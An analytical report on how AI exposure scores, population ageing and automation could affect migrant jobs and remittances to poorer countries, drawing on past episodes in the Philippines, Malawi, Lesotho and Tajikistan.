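*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses AI exposure scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor. ILO researchers collected the judgments of 1,640 workers on 2,861 tasks, taken from a Polish list of almost 30,000. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on them predicted scores for the other tasks. The scores cover 427 occupations.

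A country's exposure is the average score of its workers:

country's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of employment × occupation's score)

Suppose 60% of a country's workers are farmers with a score of 0.15, 30% are traders and cooks with a score of 0.25, and 10% are office staff with a score of 0.55. The country's exposure is then 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.22.

Murugan and colleagues calculated this average for 141 countries, and it ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. They had employment figures only for 40 broad groups of occupations, one of which includes both lawyers and musicians. An occupation also gets the same score in every country, so a secretary who keeps paper files in Dushanbe counts the same as one who works on a computer in Berlin.

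The share of white-collar workers alone explains 91% of the variation in AI exposure between countries, so national exposure measures little more than how many people work in offices. Exposure scores predict how much people in each country use Claude, ChatGPT and similar tools, but they add almost nothing to a prediction that already includes white-collar share and average income.

Replacing the ILO's scores with two American alternatives hardly changes the ranking of countries. But all three sets of scores mostly measure what AI can do with text and data, so if physical AI improves quickly, they could all be wrong about manual jobs in the same way.

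### Jobs at risk in poorer and richer countries

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's World Development Report, converts ILO scores into shares of jobs. It treats jobs with high exposure to generative AI as candidates for automation, and jobs with medium exposure as ones where AI is more likely to help the worker. By this measure, 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%, according to the World Bank's (2026) announcement of the report.

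Exposure does not show whether employers will use AI. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Usage thus differed 36-fold, while exposure differed only threefold. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for the jobs AI can most easily do fell markedly in high-income countries. The drop in poorer countries was much smaller and not statistically significant.

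Slow adoption in a poor country protects only the work done there. A Filipino bookkeeper in Chicago has an American employer, who probably already has AI software. The 4.5% figure also excludes her, because the employment data for the Philippines cover only people who work there.

Other measures of exposure give quite different results. *Global Automation Atlas* adjusts for conditions in each country and finds that the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, a 19-fold difference, compared with a 2.6-fold difference between Burundi and Luxembourg in the ILO-based scores. In every country it covers, the *Atlas* also finds more tasks where automation would only replace labor than tasks where it would only assist workers. In the World Bank's figures for developing countries, by contrast, AI could support more than three jobs for each one it could automate. The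 two results are not directly comparable, because the *Atlas* counts tasks and the World Bank counts whole jobs.

### If AI spreads to manual tasks

The World Bank also projects exposure to 2035. In its moderate scenario, which it considers the most likely, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed to AI become exposed each year, and a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10% a year, and AI spreads to routine manual work after breakthroughs in physical AI. Three quarters of all occupations become exposed, including many in farming and manufacturing, and the exposed share of employment in these countries rises above half.

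The World Bank describes the advanced scenario as a roughly fourfold increase in exposure, which implies that about 13% of employment is exposed today. Its estimates of jobs at risk and jobs that AI could support add up to 20.7%, so the scenarios seem to use a stricter definition of exposure.

The World Bank's economists ranked occupations by their exposure to generative AI and assumed that a fixed percentage of the remaining ones would become exposed each year. They did not model robots in either scenario, so they did not estimate what a robot would cost or which manual jobs it could do first. A ranking based on generative AI is a poor guide to how soon a manual job could be automated. Robotaxis already carry passengers in many American cities, but such a ranking would place driving late because a taxi driver does little that a chatbot could do.

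The advanced scenario shows how much the outlook for poorer countries depends on physical AI. But for economies that depend on remittances, the share of domestic jobs exposed is again only part of the risk. Because wages are higher in Houston than in Honduras, construction robots would probably replace Honduran migrants there long before they replaced workers at home.

### Adding exposure through remittances

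Murugan and colleagues tried to include the risk to jobs abroad in their measure of AI exposure. They argue that a country that gets part of its income from workers abroad is also exposed to AI in the places where they work. They had the data for 19 countries with remittances of at least 10% of GDP, and exposure rose in 18 of them when they included remittances.

Tajikistan is the main example. Its domestic exposure is 0.222, lower than that of almost four fifths of the countries measured. Russia, the source of 79% of its remittances, has an exposure of 0.298, and Germany, another source, has 0.333. Tajikistan's "remittance-accounted" exposure is 0.300, which would put it around the top quarter.

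The paper gives no formula for this figure, in its text or its appendix. A natural guess would be an average of domestic and foreign exposure, weighted by how much each contributes to the economy. The paper puts Tajikistan's remittances at 47.9% of GDP in 2024, slightly above the 45% cited earlier. With that weight, the result is

0.521 × 0.222 + 0.479 × 0.300 ≈ 0.26

This is close to the middle of the ranking. Even 0.26 may be slightly too high, because most remittances are not part of GDP. If they are added to it, they make up 32% of the combined total (47.9 / 147.9), and the average is 0.25.

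The published 0.300 fits a different calculation, which averages the exposure of the countries the money comes from and gives no weight to jobs in Tajikistan. Russia contributes 0.79 × 0.298 ≈ 0.235. The total reaches 0.300 if the other countries have an average exposure of about 0.31, which is plausible given Germany's score. The figure therefore appears to measure the exposure of Tajikistan's remittances, not of its whole economy.

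On this reading, the rise in exposure in 18 of 19 countries is unsurprising, because people usually migrate to richer countries, which have more office workers. The size of the remittances does not affect the score. The United Arab Emirates scores 0.281, Russia 0.298 and the United States 0.323, so any country whose migrants all work in these three places would score between 0.28 and 0.32, whether remittances were 10% or 45% of its GDP.

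Each destination's share of the money is a 2021 estimate, not a record of transfers, while the remittance totals are mostly from 2024. Much has changed in Russia since 2021, but this affects the score very little. If Russia's share had fallen from 79% to 60% and the other sources had kept their average of 0.31, Tajikistan's score would still be about 0.30.

Missing scores for destination countries are a bigger problem. Among the Gulf states, only the United Arab Emirates has an exposure score. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait have none, and Murugan and colleagues did not estimate the missing scores. Nepal's migrants work in all of these countries, so the calculation leaves out much of the money they send home.

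### Migrants do not have average jobs

A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats Tajik workers in Russia as if they had the average job there. That average includes accountants, teachers and civil servants, while the Tajiks mostly build, drive, load and clean, and generative AI can do little of that work.

The paper's estimates allow a rough correction. Across countries, exposure rises by about 0.024 for every additional 10 percentage points of white-collar employment, and the fitted line implies a score of about 0.18 for a workforce with no white-collar jobs. The table applies this score to Tajik migrants, again with remittances weighted at 47.9%.

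| What the score includes | Tajikistan's exposure |
|---|---|
| Jobs in Tajikistan only | 0.22 |
| Average jobs in the countries that remittances come from | 0.30 |
| Both, weighted by remittances as a share of GDP | 0.26 |
| Both, if no migrant has an office job | 0.20 |

With this correction, remittances lower Tajikistan's exposure instead of raising it. The estimate of 0.18 is crude because it comes from comparing whole countries, and in those with few office workers most people farm. Builders and drivers in Russia could score somewhat higher or lower than farmers. But remittances would raise Tajikistan's exposure to generative AI only if migrants scored above 0.222, which on the fitted line would require about 16% of them to hold office jobs.

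A destination's average exposure could still affect migrants indirectly, through what office workers spend on building and cleaning, as in Mandelman and Zlate's model. But AI could make office workers in Moscow richer or put them out of work, so the score alone can't show whether high exposure in Russia is good or bad for Tajik families.

For other sending countries, the average may understate migrants' exposure. Generative AI can do much of the work of Indian software engineers in the United States, so a score based on average American jobs is probably too low for them.

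### Central Americans in the United States

Scoring migrants on the jobs they actually have can avoid the problem. Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz (2025) did this for migrants from Central America and the Dominican Republic in *The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States*. They used a large American household survey from 2021 to identify the occupations of people who had arrived in the previous three years. To measure exposure to language models, they used a score that counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality.

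For the median migrant from the region, 16% of tasks were exposed, compared with 44% for US workers. Murugan and colleagues give Hondurans and Salvadorans the American average, which therefore greatly overstates how much of the migrants' work generative AI can do.

Viollaz and colleagues also applied an older measure by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated the probability that computers and mobile robots could automate each occupation. On this measure, the same migrants had the highest average probability of any group, at about 70%. The contrast is just as sharp between countries within the region.

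| Migrants from | At least 10% of tasks exposed to language models | At least 50% of tasks exposed | Average probability of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 32% of workers | 4% of workers | 77% |
| Panama | 98% of workers | 29% of workers | 35% |

Guatemalans in the United States work largely in construction, while Panamanians more often have office jobs. A score based on average American jobs would treat both groups as equally exposed to AI. The Panamanian figures are less precise because few people emigrate from Panama.

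Frey and Osborne estimated whether automation was technically feasible, not whether it would be profitable or when it would happen, so the 70% does not mean that seven in ten of these migrants will lose their jobs. They also scored whole occupations rather than tasks. A task-based version of the measure exists, but the survey behind it includes too few migrants. Because machines do little construction or cleaning work today, the 70% is best read as a sign that robots threaten these migrants more than chatbots do.

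Past experience also suggests caution about inferring lost remittances from exposed jobs. In 1970, nearly half of recent migrants from the region worked in production jobs, mostly in factories. An exposure score at the time could have correctly rated many of these jobs as easy to automate. By 2021 the share in production jobs had fallen to 8%, but far more migrants were arriving, and they had moved into work that machines could not do, most often construction.

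Real hourly wages of recent arrivals from the region, however, grew by only 0.2% a year between 2000 and 2021. Viollaz and colleagues link this to the growth of low-skilled work and to the migrants' low schooling, which hardly improved. So even if automation doesn't reduce the number of migrants, each may have little more to send home than before.

Education can also be a misleading guide to exposure, because exposure depends on the job a migrant actually does. Nearly half of highly educated migrants from the region worked in jobs that require only low or mid-level skills, compared with about 20% of highly educated workers born in the United States.

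Viollaz and colleagues also studied industrial robots in 741 American commuting zones. They found no association between new robots and the total number of migrants from the region in either 2000–2010 or 2010–2019. In the second period, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 60 fewer highly educated migrants in a zone and a lower employment rate among those living there. The researchers had no instrument to separate the effect of robots from other causes, such as stricter immigration enforcement, and do not claim that robots caused the decline.

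### Migrants in Malaysia

Many migrants from Indonesia, Bangladesh and Nepal work in Malaysia on farms and building sites and in factories. The government wants to reduce their number and sees automation as a way to do it. The World Bank's *Migration, Automation, and the Malaysian Labor Market* (2024) again looked at the jobs migrants do, but measured how routine the tasks were. It found that migrants were more likely than Malaysians to have routine jobs, which may make the migrants easier to replace.

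This measure fits industrial robots and conventional software better than generative AI. A migrant who assembles electronics in Penang and a Guatemalan roofer in Texas both have low exposure to chatbots, but an ordinary robot arm may be able to do the factory job.

Automation would still affect more Malaysians than migrants, because Malaysians outnumber them. The World Bank's economists also found that, apart from the supply of cheap migrant labor, the main barrier to automation was the high cost of the technology. They expect automation to change which migrants Malaysia needs but not to end the demand for them, partly because an ageing population will need more care workers. They describe care jobs as impossible to automate, which fits the evidence so far from Japanese nursing homes.

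## Forecasts of demand for migrants: ageing populations and automation

Exposure scores measure what machines could do, but a country's demand for migrants also depends on the size of its own workforce, which has started to shrink in most rich countries. Some economists therefore expect these countries to need many more migrants, while others expect machines to do the work instead.

### The shrinking workforce

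The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, projects that the number of people of working age (20 to 64) will fall by 8% across its members by 2060, and by more than 30% in a quarter of them (*Job markets remain resilient but population ageing will cause significant labour shortages*, 2025). The projected fall is 23% in Germany, as reported in The International's *Austria's Workforce to Shrink by 24% by 2060*, and 34%, or 12 million people, in Italy, as Giorgio Pogliotti reported for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Meanwhile, the number of old people is growing. For every 100 people of working age, the OECD counted 19 people aged 65 or over in 1980 and 31 in 2023, and it projects 52 in 2060.

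Clemens, Dempster and Calderone estimate a much larger need for workers in *Leveraging AI to Expand Skilled Labour Mobility*. They write that by 2050, OECD countries will have 92 million fewer people of prime working age and over 100 million more people above 65, and would need 400 million more workers to keep today's ratio between the two groups. Their figure of 92 million is larger than the OECD's 8% decline, or about 65 million people, probably because they use different age limits or leave out future immigration.

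Most of the 400 million comes from the growing number of old people. Keeping the ratio at 31 old people per 100 of working age requires about 3.2 more workers for each additional old person, so 100 million more old people require some 320 million more workers. The other 92 million would replace the workers lost. The total exceeds the number of international migrants in the world today, and no government plans anything like it. The total shows how fast these countries are ageing, but is not a forecast of how many people employers will hire. The need would be smaller if more women worked and people retired later, both of which the OECD recommends.

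### Scarce labor worldwide

*From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens 2025) argues that labor is becoming scarce everywhere. Around 2022, the world's fertility rate fell below 2.3 children per woman, the level that keeps the population from shrinking in the long run. Using UN projections that assume no migration, Clemens finds that between 2026 and 2046 the workforce would collapse in much of Europe and in China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand. It would also fall substantially in the United States, Brazil and Malaysia. Most new workers would come from the poorer countries of Africa, followed by South Asia.

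Some countries that now send migrants would also run short of workers. The number of working-age people per old person would drop from 8.0 to 4.1 in Mexico and from 8.9 to 4.5 in Indonesia. Latin America's workforce would stop growing. Remittances to the region could then decline because fewer young people leave, even if American employers wanted more of them. Nepal and Pakistan would be better placed to benefit from the shortage of workers.

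Clemens thinks automation can give only a temporary boost. In the growth theory he relies on, living standards rise in the long run because people have new ideas, and a shrinking population has fewer new ideas. This argument assumes that machines cannot do research.

### An artificial reason to invent machines

The economist Lant Pritchett, whose argument Korinek and Stiglitz took up, believes that rich countries are inventing machines to relieve a labor shortage they created by restricting migration. In *The Future of Jobs Is Facing One, Maybe Two, of the Biggest Price Distortions*, Pritchett (2019) compares the pay of similar low-skilled workers in the United States and in their home countries, adjusting for prices and for the possibility that the most able people migrate. An Indian worker earns about $23,800 a year in the United States and $4,000 at home, and a Yemeni worker earns about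 $23,000 and $1,400.

A tariff on labor would have to be 493% for India and 1,537% for Yemen to produce the same wage gap as the border does. The American sugar quota, which economists often cite as an extreme trade barrier, was equivalent to a tariff of 160% in 1987.

Pritchett argues that high wages in rich countries lead some of the world's best engineers, who are scarce, to work on saving labor, which is abundant worldwide. He compares this to the way a carbon tax leads firms to develop cleaner technology. His main example is the self-driving truck, since millions of people abroad would gladly drive trucks at American wages. "False necessity is the mother of dumb invention," he said at Brookings' *People over Robots* (2023), a public debate in Washington. He added that such inventions spread, citing a French supermarket chain that had introduced self-checkout in Kenya, where many people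 need jobs.

The growers who bought harvesters after the bracero program ended behaved as Pritchett would expect. But his percentages measure how much a worker gains by moving, not how much border restrictions redirect research. If rich countries opened their borders, their wages for this work would fall, but probably not to Yemeni levels, so labor costs would change less for inventors than the wage gap suggests. Firms also automate work that migrants already do, such as app-based driving in San Francisco. Generative AI mainly saves office work, and limits on low-skilled immigration do little to raise the cost of that work.

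### Do ageing countries automate instead?

There is good evidence that ageing leads factories to buy robots. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared 60 countries from 1993 to 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. In countries where this ratio was expected to rise by 10 percentage points more between 1990 and 2025, industry added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

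The relationship between ageing and robot purchases also held when ageing was predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later robot purchases could not have influenced. Ageing countries did not buy more computers or non-automatic machines. This supports the explanation that firms were using robots to replace middle-aged production workers, who were becoming scarce.

However, robots made up for only a small part of the missing workers. If the ratio rises from 30% to 40%, the share of adults who are middle-aged falls from about 77% to 71%. If factories are affected equally, they lose about 70 of every thousand middle-aged workers. To replace them all, each of the 1.6 additional robots would have to do the work of more than 40 people.

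The study is about industrial robots in factories, whereas ageing increases demand for care. It also leaves out several of the migrant destinations that matter most for remittances. Acemoglu and Restrepo excluded Russia because its robot statistics had changed, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates because they had few robots and immigration heavily influences their age structure.

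In their model, robots do not lower wages in a country that develops them in response to its own labor shortage, but they can lower wages in a country that only adopts them. A machine developed to address Japan's shortage could therefore replace migrant workers in a country that has no shortage.

### Karp's claim

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, went much further at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. He said AI made it "hard to imagine why we should have large-scale immigration", except for people with very specialized skills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026).

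*Palantir CEO says AI 'will destroy' humanities jobs* (Munis, 2026) reports that Karp expected AI to destroy many office jobs, especially those of humanities graduates, and to leave enough work for citizens with vocational training. He did not argue that robots would pick crops or clean hotels. Citizens would presumably do the work for which employers now recruit migrants. This is plausible for electricians and factory technicians, but it is less plausible that a former paralegal would pick strawberries, or move to a town where a nursing home needs night staff, unless the pay rose a great deal.

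Karp could be right, but his company, Palantir, benefits if governments believe him, because it sells both AI and software for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the US deportation agency, ICE, gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a system that helps select people for deportation and tracks departures. A renewal in September raised the value to about $60 million, which is small compared with Palantir's 2024 revenue of $2.87 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted. A month after Karp spoke, ICE's parent department agreed to buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's software over five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026). The department also does work unrelated to immigration.

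### How much automation Italy would need

The OECD expects Italy's working-age population to fall by 34% by 2060. A simple projection shows how fast automation would have to proceed to replace the missing workers. It assumes that output per worker keeps growing at 0.31% a year, its rate from 2006 to 2019, for the 36 years from 2024. It also assumes that the share of working-age people with jobs stays the same and that Italy wants to keep its total output at today's level.

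| 2024 = 100 | Workers | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060, past trend | 66 | 112 | 74 |
| 2060, faster automation | 66 | 152 | 100 |
| 2060, more migrants | 89 | 112 | 100 |

On the past trend, output falls by 26%. To prevent this with machines alone, output per worker would have to grow by

(100 / 66)^(1/36) − 1 ≈ 1.16% a year

This is almost four times the past rate and means machines would have to take over an extra 0.85% of the remaining work every year. If Italy instead relied on migrants, it would need about 8.3 million more people of working age by 2060, or 230,000 a year. Its government plans to issue nearly 500,000 entry permits to foreign workers in 2026–2028, or about 167,000 a year. Population projections usually assume some immigration, so the 230,000 would probably come on top of that.

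Many rich countries have grown by more than 1.16% a year for decades at a time. The OECD as a whole would need a smaller improvement. Ageing would slow its growth in GDP per person from 1% a year to 0.6%, according to DevelopmentAid's *OECD warns aging populations threaten economic growth*, so an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual productivity growth would offset it.

Experts disagreed about whether AI would deliver this. In July 2025 the OECD's employment director, Stefano Scarpetta, suggested that it would not be enough (*Older workers will have to delay retirement as fertility 'plummets', warns OECD*, The Irish Times, 2025). Hirsch (2026), in *Demographic change, technology change and migration*, set out low and high estimates of AI's effect on productivity and judged it too soon to conclude that the need for migrants would disappear.

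Even if automation closed the gap in total output, Italy could still be short of particular workers. If generative AI doubled the output of Italian accountants, GDP would rise, but the number of care workers would not, unless some accountants changed jobs. Families might hire more migrant care workers, because they could afford more care. Replacing those migrants would take physical AI, and the care robots studied in Japan have not clearly reduced the need for staff.

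### Slow ageing and fast AI

Population forecasts are fairly firm for the next few decades, because everyone who will be 20 or older in 2046 is already alive. Forecasts of births are less certain. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* describes a study that projects world population will peak 30 years earlier than the UN expects, and 1.3 billion lower. But a child born in 2035 will not join the workforce until the 2050s, so even a large error in forecasting births would hardly change forecasts of the number of workers before then.

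Forecasts of AI can change within months. In December 2025, a new model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would fully automate coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). A few months later, one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecasts barely changed in August.

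The forecast dates then moved much closer in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, the speedup from AI that this estimate implies had less than a 4% chance.

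The predicted year could change again, but AI could transform office work long before ageing has its full effect. If the decline is steady, the OECD's working-age population will shrink by only about 1% in the next five years, and Italy's by about 6%.

This forecast concerns white-collar work. Before such an AI could replace migrants in manual jobs, companies would have to design, build and sell robots, which could take years. AIs that do research might speed up the design. They would also weaken Clemens's argument that automation has a limit, because new ideas would no longer depend on the number of people.

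### Who gets in

A shortage of workers raises remittances only if governments let migrants in. Where a government already issues fewer work permits than employers request, an ageing population increases the number of unmet requests, not the number of migrants.

Governments may also use automation as a reason to admit fewer migrants. Matt Yglesias, the journalist who moderated the Brookings debate, described the view that self-driving cars could end a bitter political dispute by removing the need for immigrant taxi drivers. Malaysia's government already hopes to replace migrants with machines. Clemens, by contrast, calls it "denial" to expect an army of "tender, empathetic robots" to look after ageing societies.

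If ministers accepted Karp's argument and cut visas now, Honduran families could lose their income years before robots could do their relatives' work. Employers would then have to buy whatever machines were available or produce less, and the falling number of migrants might look like proof that the forecast was right.

Pritchett proposes separating permission to work from citizenship. Rich countries would admit many more people for limited periods, and a regulated industry would recruit, train, place and protect them and make sure they went home. Voters might accept larger numbers on these terms, and workers whose families stay behind have more reason to send money home. But such workers would be easier to replace, because a government could stop renewing their permits once a machine could do the job.

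Ageing countries may not recruit workers from the economies that depend most on remittances, or for the jobs that migrants from those economies do now. Italy is training workers in partner countries for sectors with staff shortages, and Clemens also wants migration to be skilled, so a nurse may get a visa where a laborer would not. In the Gulf, where most workers are foreign, demand for migrants depends more on oil and construction than on the age of the citizens. The United States, where most Honduran and Salvadoran migrants work, will age more slowly than other countries, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026).

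## What happened in sending countries when migrant jobs or earnings fell

No country has yet lost most of its migrant jobs to AI, but several have lost migrant jobs or earnings for other reasons. Economists have followed some of these countries for decades afterwards.

| Episode | Cause | What migrants lost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, 1974 | The government's ban on mine recruitment | Over 100,000 jobs | Permanent |
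| Lesotho, from the late 1980s | Decline of South African gold mining | Most mining jobs | Permanent |
| Philippines, 1997 | Asian financial crisis | Nothing in most cases, but some gained much less than others | Two decades |
| Philippines, 2005 | New Japanese entry rules | About 70,000 new contracts a year | Permanent |
| Tajikistan, 2009 | Russian recession | Jobs and the value of the ruble | About two years |
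| Tajikistan, 2015 | Russian recession and cheap oil | Mainly the value of the ruble | Several years |
| Worldwide, 2020 | Pandemic | Jobs and the ability to travel | About a year |
| Gulf states, 2026 | Iran war | Some jobs | Not yet clear |

### Filipino families after the 1997 crisis

In June 1997, 6% of households in the Philippines had a member working abroad. A financial crisis began in Thailand the next month and moved Asian currencies by very different amounts. By late 1998, the US dollar and the Saudi riyal had gained 52% against the Philippine peso and the Taiwanese dollar 26%, while the Malaysian and Korean currencies had fallen slightly. Filipino maids had not chosen where to work with these changes in mind, but those in Hong Kong could suddenly send their families many more pesos than before, while those in Malaysia could not.

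*International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment* (Yang 2008) compared 1,646 households before and after the crisis. When a migrant's currency rose by 10% against the peso, the family received 6% more pesos. It would have received 10% more if the migrant had kept sending the same amount of foreign money, so migrants sent a little less when their currency rose. This implies that migrants with weaker currencies sent a little more, which partly made up for the lower exchange rate.

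Exchange rates affected families' schooling and investment but had little effect on their everyday consumption. Yang's estimates imply that if the currency a migrant relative earned rose by 16 percentage points less, children aged 10 to 17 were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be students. They also worked about 20 minutes more a week, compared with an average of just over an hour. The family was 2.2 points less likely to start a new kind of business, and the migrant was 2 points more likely to come home within 15 months.

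Almost all of these families gained from the crisis, so Yang compared large gains with small ones. Families that lost their remittances altogether would probably have to cut food as well as school fees. They might also be poorer than Yang's households, 83% of which owned a television.

The currency changes that Yang treated as temporary lasted for two decades, so Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Abundance from Abroad*, could study their long-run effects on whole provinces. They used government records of work contracts to find where each province's migrants earned their money. In 1995, for example, Bulacan's migrants in Japan earned 3,540 pesos per resident of the province, while Leyte's earned only 332 per resident, so the value of the yen mattered much more to Bulacan.

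Provinces whose initial gain was one standard deviation larger had 13.9% more migrant income and 6.5% more domestic income, which excludes money from abroad, 12 to 18 years later. Domestic income made up three quarters of the total income gain. Families had paid for more education, which led to better jobs at home and abroad, and household businesses had grown.

The total gain was 2,265 pesos per person, which the published figures imply was at least 24 times the initial gain in migrant income. If the process also works in reverse, a permanent loss of remittances would cost far more than the first year's fall. But it may not be fully reversible, since a province keeps its graduates and workshops when the money stops.

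### Entertainers shut out of Japan

In 2004, a quarter of all Filipinos starting a new contract abroad were "overseas performing artists", nearly all of them women who worked as hostesses in Japanese nightclubs. After the United States described them as victims of trafficking, Japan began to require two years of training or education in performance and stopped accepting the Philippine government's certificates. The number leaving each year fell from 71,108 in 2004 to about 6,700 in 2006 and 925 in 2011.

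*The unintended consequences of migration policy on origin-country labor market decisions* (Theoharides, 2020) compares provinces that had sent many entertainers with those that had sent few. Incomes fell in the provinces that had sent many, and more children and adults there worked or looked for work. An earlier version, *Banned from the Band* (Theoharides, 2015), gives more detail.

Total migration fell by more than the number of entertainer jobs lost, so other work abroad did not make up the difference. A province with many entertainers (at the 75th percentile) lost 127 more of them than a province with few (at the 25th), and 167 more migrants in total. Fewer people also left to work as maids, carpenters and factory hands. Theoharides suggests that recruitment agencies stopped visiting these areas and that families could no longer pay the fees for another relative to go. The entertainers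 averaged 9.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.3 for contract workers overall, and other occupations already had more applicants than places.

For each entertainer who could no longer go, about 1.5 more women were unemployed and 0.8 more children aged 5 to 12 were working at least an hour a week. More adults took seasonal or casual jobs. The effects on migration and work persisted in 2011, and the number of people looking for extra work had grown.

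Some of the estimates imply that 24 people joined the labor force for each migrant who stayed home, which is hard to believe. Theoharides points out that an entertainer earned $1,857 a month and the average worker in the Philippines $87, so it would take about 21 local workers to replace an entertainer's pay. But entertainers' contracts lasted less than five months on average, and they presumably did not send all their pay home. The fall in total migration also becomes statistically uncertain when the four districts of Metro Manila are excluded. The new rules were meant to protect women from abuse, and the labor data do not show how many they protected.

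### Malawi and Lesotho after the mines stopped hiring

South African gold mines recruited men from across southern Africa for most of the 20th century. In 1967 a treaty lifted the limit on recruitment in Malawi, and the number of Malawians in the mines tripled to about 120,000. In April 1974 a plane carrying miners home crashed and killed more than 70 of them. Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, then banned recruitment and called all the Malawian miners home.

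Banda lifted the ban in 1977, but the jobs did not come back. By then the mining companies had turned to South African workers, as Dinkelman and Mariotti (2016) explain in *How labour migration raises human capital in sending communities*. A three-year interruption was enough to make employers change how they operated, as American tomato growers did after the bracero program ended.

Yet the best-known findings from Malawi show gains in schooling. *The Long Run Effects of Labor Migration on Human Capital Formation* (Dinkelman and Mariotti, 2015) compared districts that had a recruiting station with districts that had none. People who were of school age during the boom or the ban got 0.12 to 0.18 more years of schooling in the districts with stations, a gain of 5% to 7% over the adult average of 2.5 years.

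The reason is that the miners came home with money. Their contracts deferred about 60% of their wages until they returned. When Banda recalled them all at once, Malawi received up to a quarter of the earnings from the whole migration boom within 19 months. The average payout was $73 per miner, in a country where GDP per person had been $63 in 1970.

In *Labor Migration, Capital Accumulation, and the Structure of Rural Labor Markets*, Dinkelman, Kumchulesi and Mariotti (2024) compared districts by the size of these payouts, which depended partly on how far the miners were through their two-year contracts. In districts with larger payouts, more workers left farming over the next 30 years for jobs in shops, construction and other services. The change was greatest among women, who had never worked in the mines.

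This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Philippines because it covers only 24 districts and includes no employment data from before the ban. Dinkelman and colleagues also note that they cannot tell whether the shift would have been larger if migration had continued. Their results show that migrants' savings can do lasting good, but they do not suggest that Malawi benefited from losing the jobs.

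Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa, depended on the same mines even more. For most of the 20th century, as many as half of its men worked temporarily in South Africa, according to the Migration Policy Institute. From the late 1980s, the mines cut jobs as the gold price fell, the ore ran out and wages rose. Over two decades, the number of miners from Lesotho fell from well over 100,000 to fewer than 50,000.

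Miners still brought Lesotho 625.5 million maloti (about $170 million) in foreign currency in 1995, according to *Emerging Trends* (Foulo 1996), a paper from the country's central bank. In October 1995, South Africa decided to offer foreign miners permanent residence, so Lesotho could lose remittances even from men who kept their jobs if they settled in South Africa with their families.

In Lesotho, many families that lost a mining income went back to farming. Molefe (2010), in *Socio-economic impacts of mine retrenchments on household livelihoods in Lesotho*, found that some grew food for themselves and others invested in commercial farming. More women went to South Africa to work, so migration continued in other jobs. Malephane (2024), in *Many Basotho eye jobs in South Africa, but most favour limited in-migration*, reports that remittances still made up about 24% of GDP in 2023 and describes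 high unemployment and persistent poverty.

Nobody has measured the effect of the mining job losses on Lesotho as carefully as Theoharides measured the effect of Japan's rules. The whole country lost work at once, so there is no obvious comparison group, and an HIV epidemic and a political crisis in the same years make the effect of the job losses hard to isolate.

### Tajikistan and the Russian recessions

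In dollar terms, Tajikistan's remittances fell by roughly 30% in 2009 and by about a third in 2015. The Russian economy shrank in both years, but judging by exchange rates, migrants' losses seem to have differed between the two.

In 2009 the ruble was worth about 22% less in dollars than in 2008. If remittances fell by 30%, migrants also sent about 10% fewer rubles (0.70 / 0.78 ≈ 0.90), which fits a loss of jobs and working hours on Russian building sites. In 2015 the ruble fell by about 37% against the dollar, more than remittances fell. Tajiks in Russia therefore sent at least as many rubles as before, although new permit rules and entry bans had made it harder to work there. Their families lost income mainly because each ruble was worth less in dollars.

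Remittances to Tajikistan passed their 2008 level again by 2011. The recovery after 2015 took much longer, and remittances did not exceed their 2013 peak until 2022. Official GDP still grew by about 4% in 2009 and 6% in 2015, but those figures may overstate growth, and GDP can keep growing while families buy fewer imports. The strain was clearer in the currency, which lost about a quarter of its value in 2015, and in the banks, two of which the government had to rescue in 2016.

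### The pandemic and the Iran war

In April 2020 the World Bank forecast that remittances to low- and middle-income countries would fall by about 20% that year, but they fell by less than 2%. Many migrants worked in food production, health care and delivery, which continued during lockdowns. Some received government support in the countries where they worked, and others drew on their savings. With borders closed, migrants could no longer carry cash home and used banks and apps instead. The official totals therefore included some money that had previously gone uncounted, and families may have lost more than those totals show.

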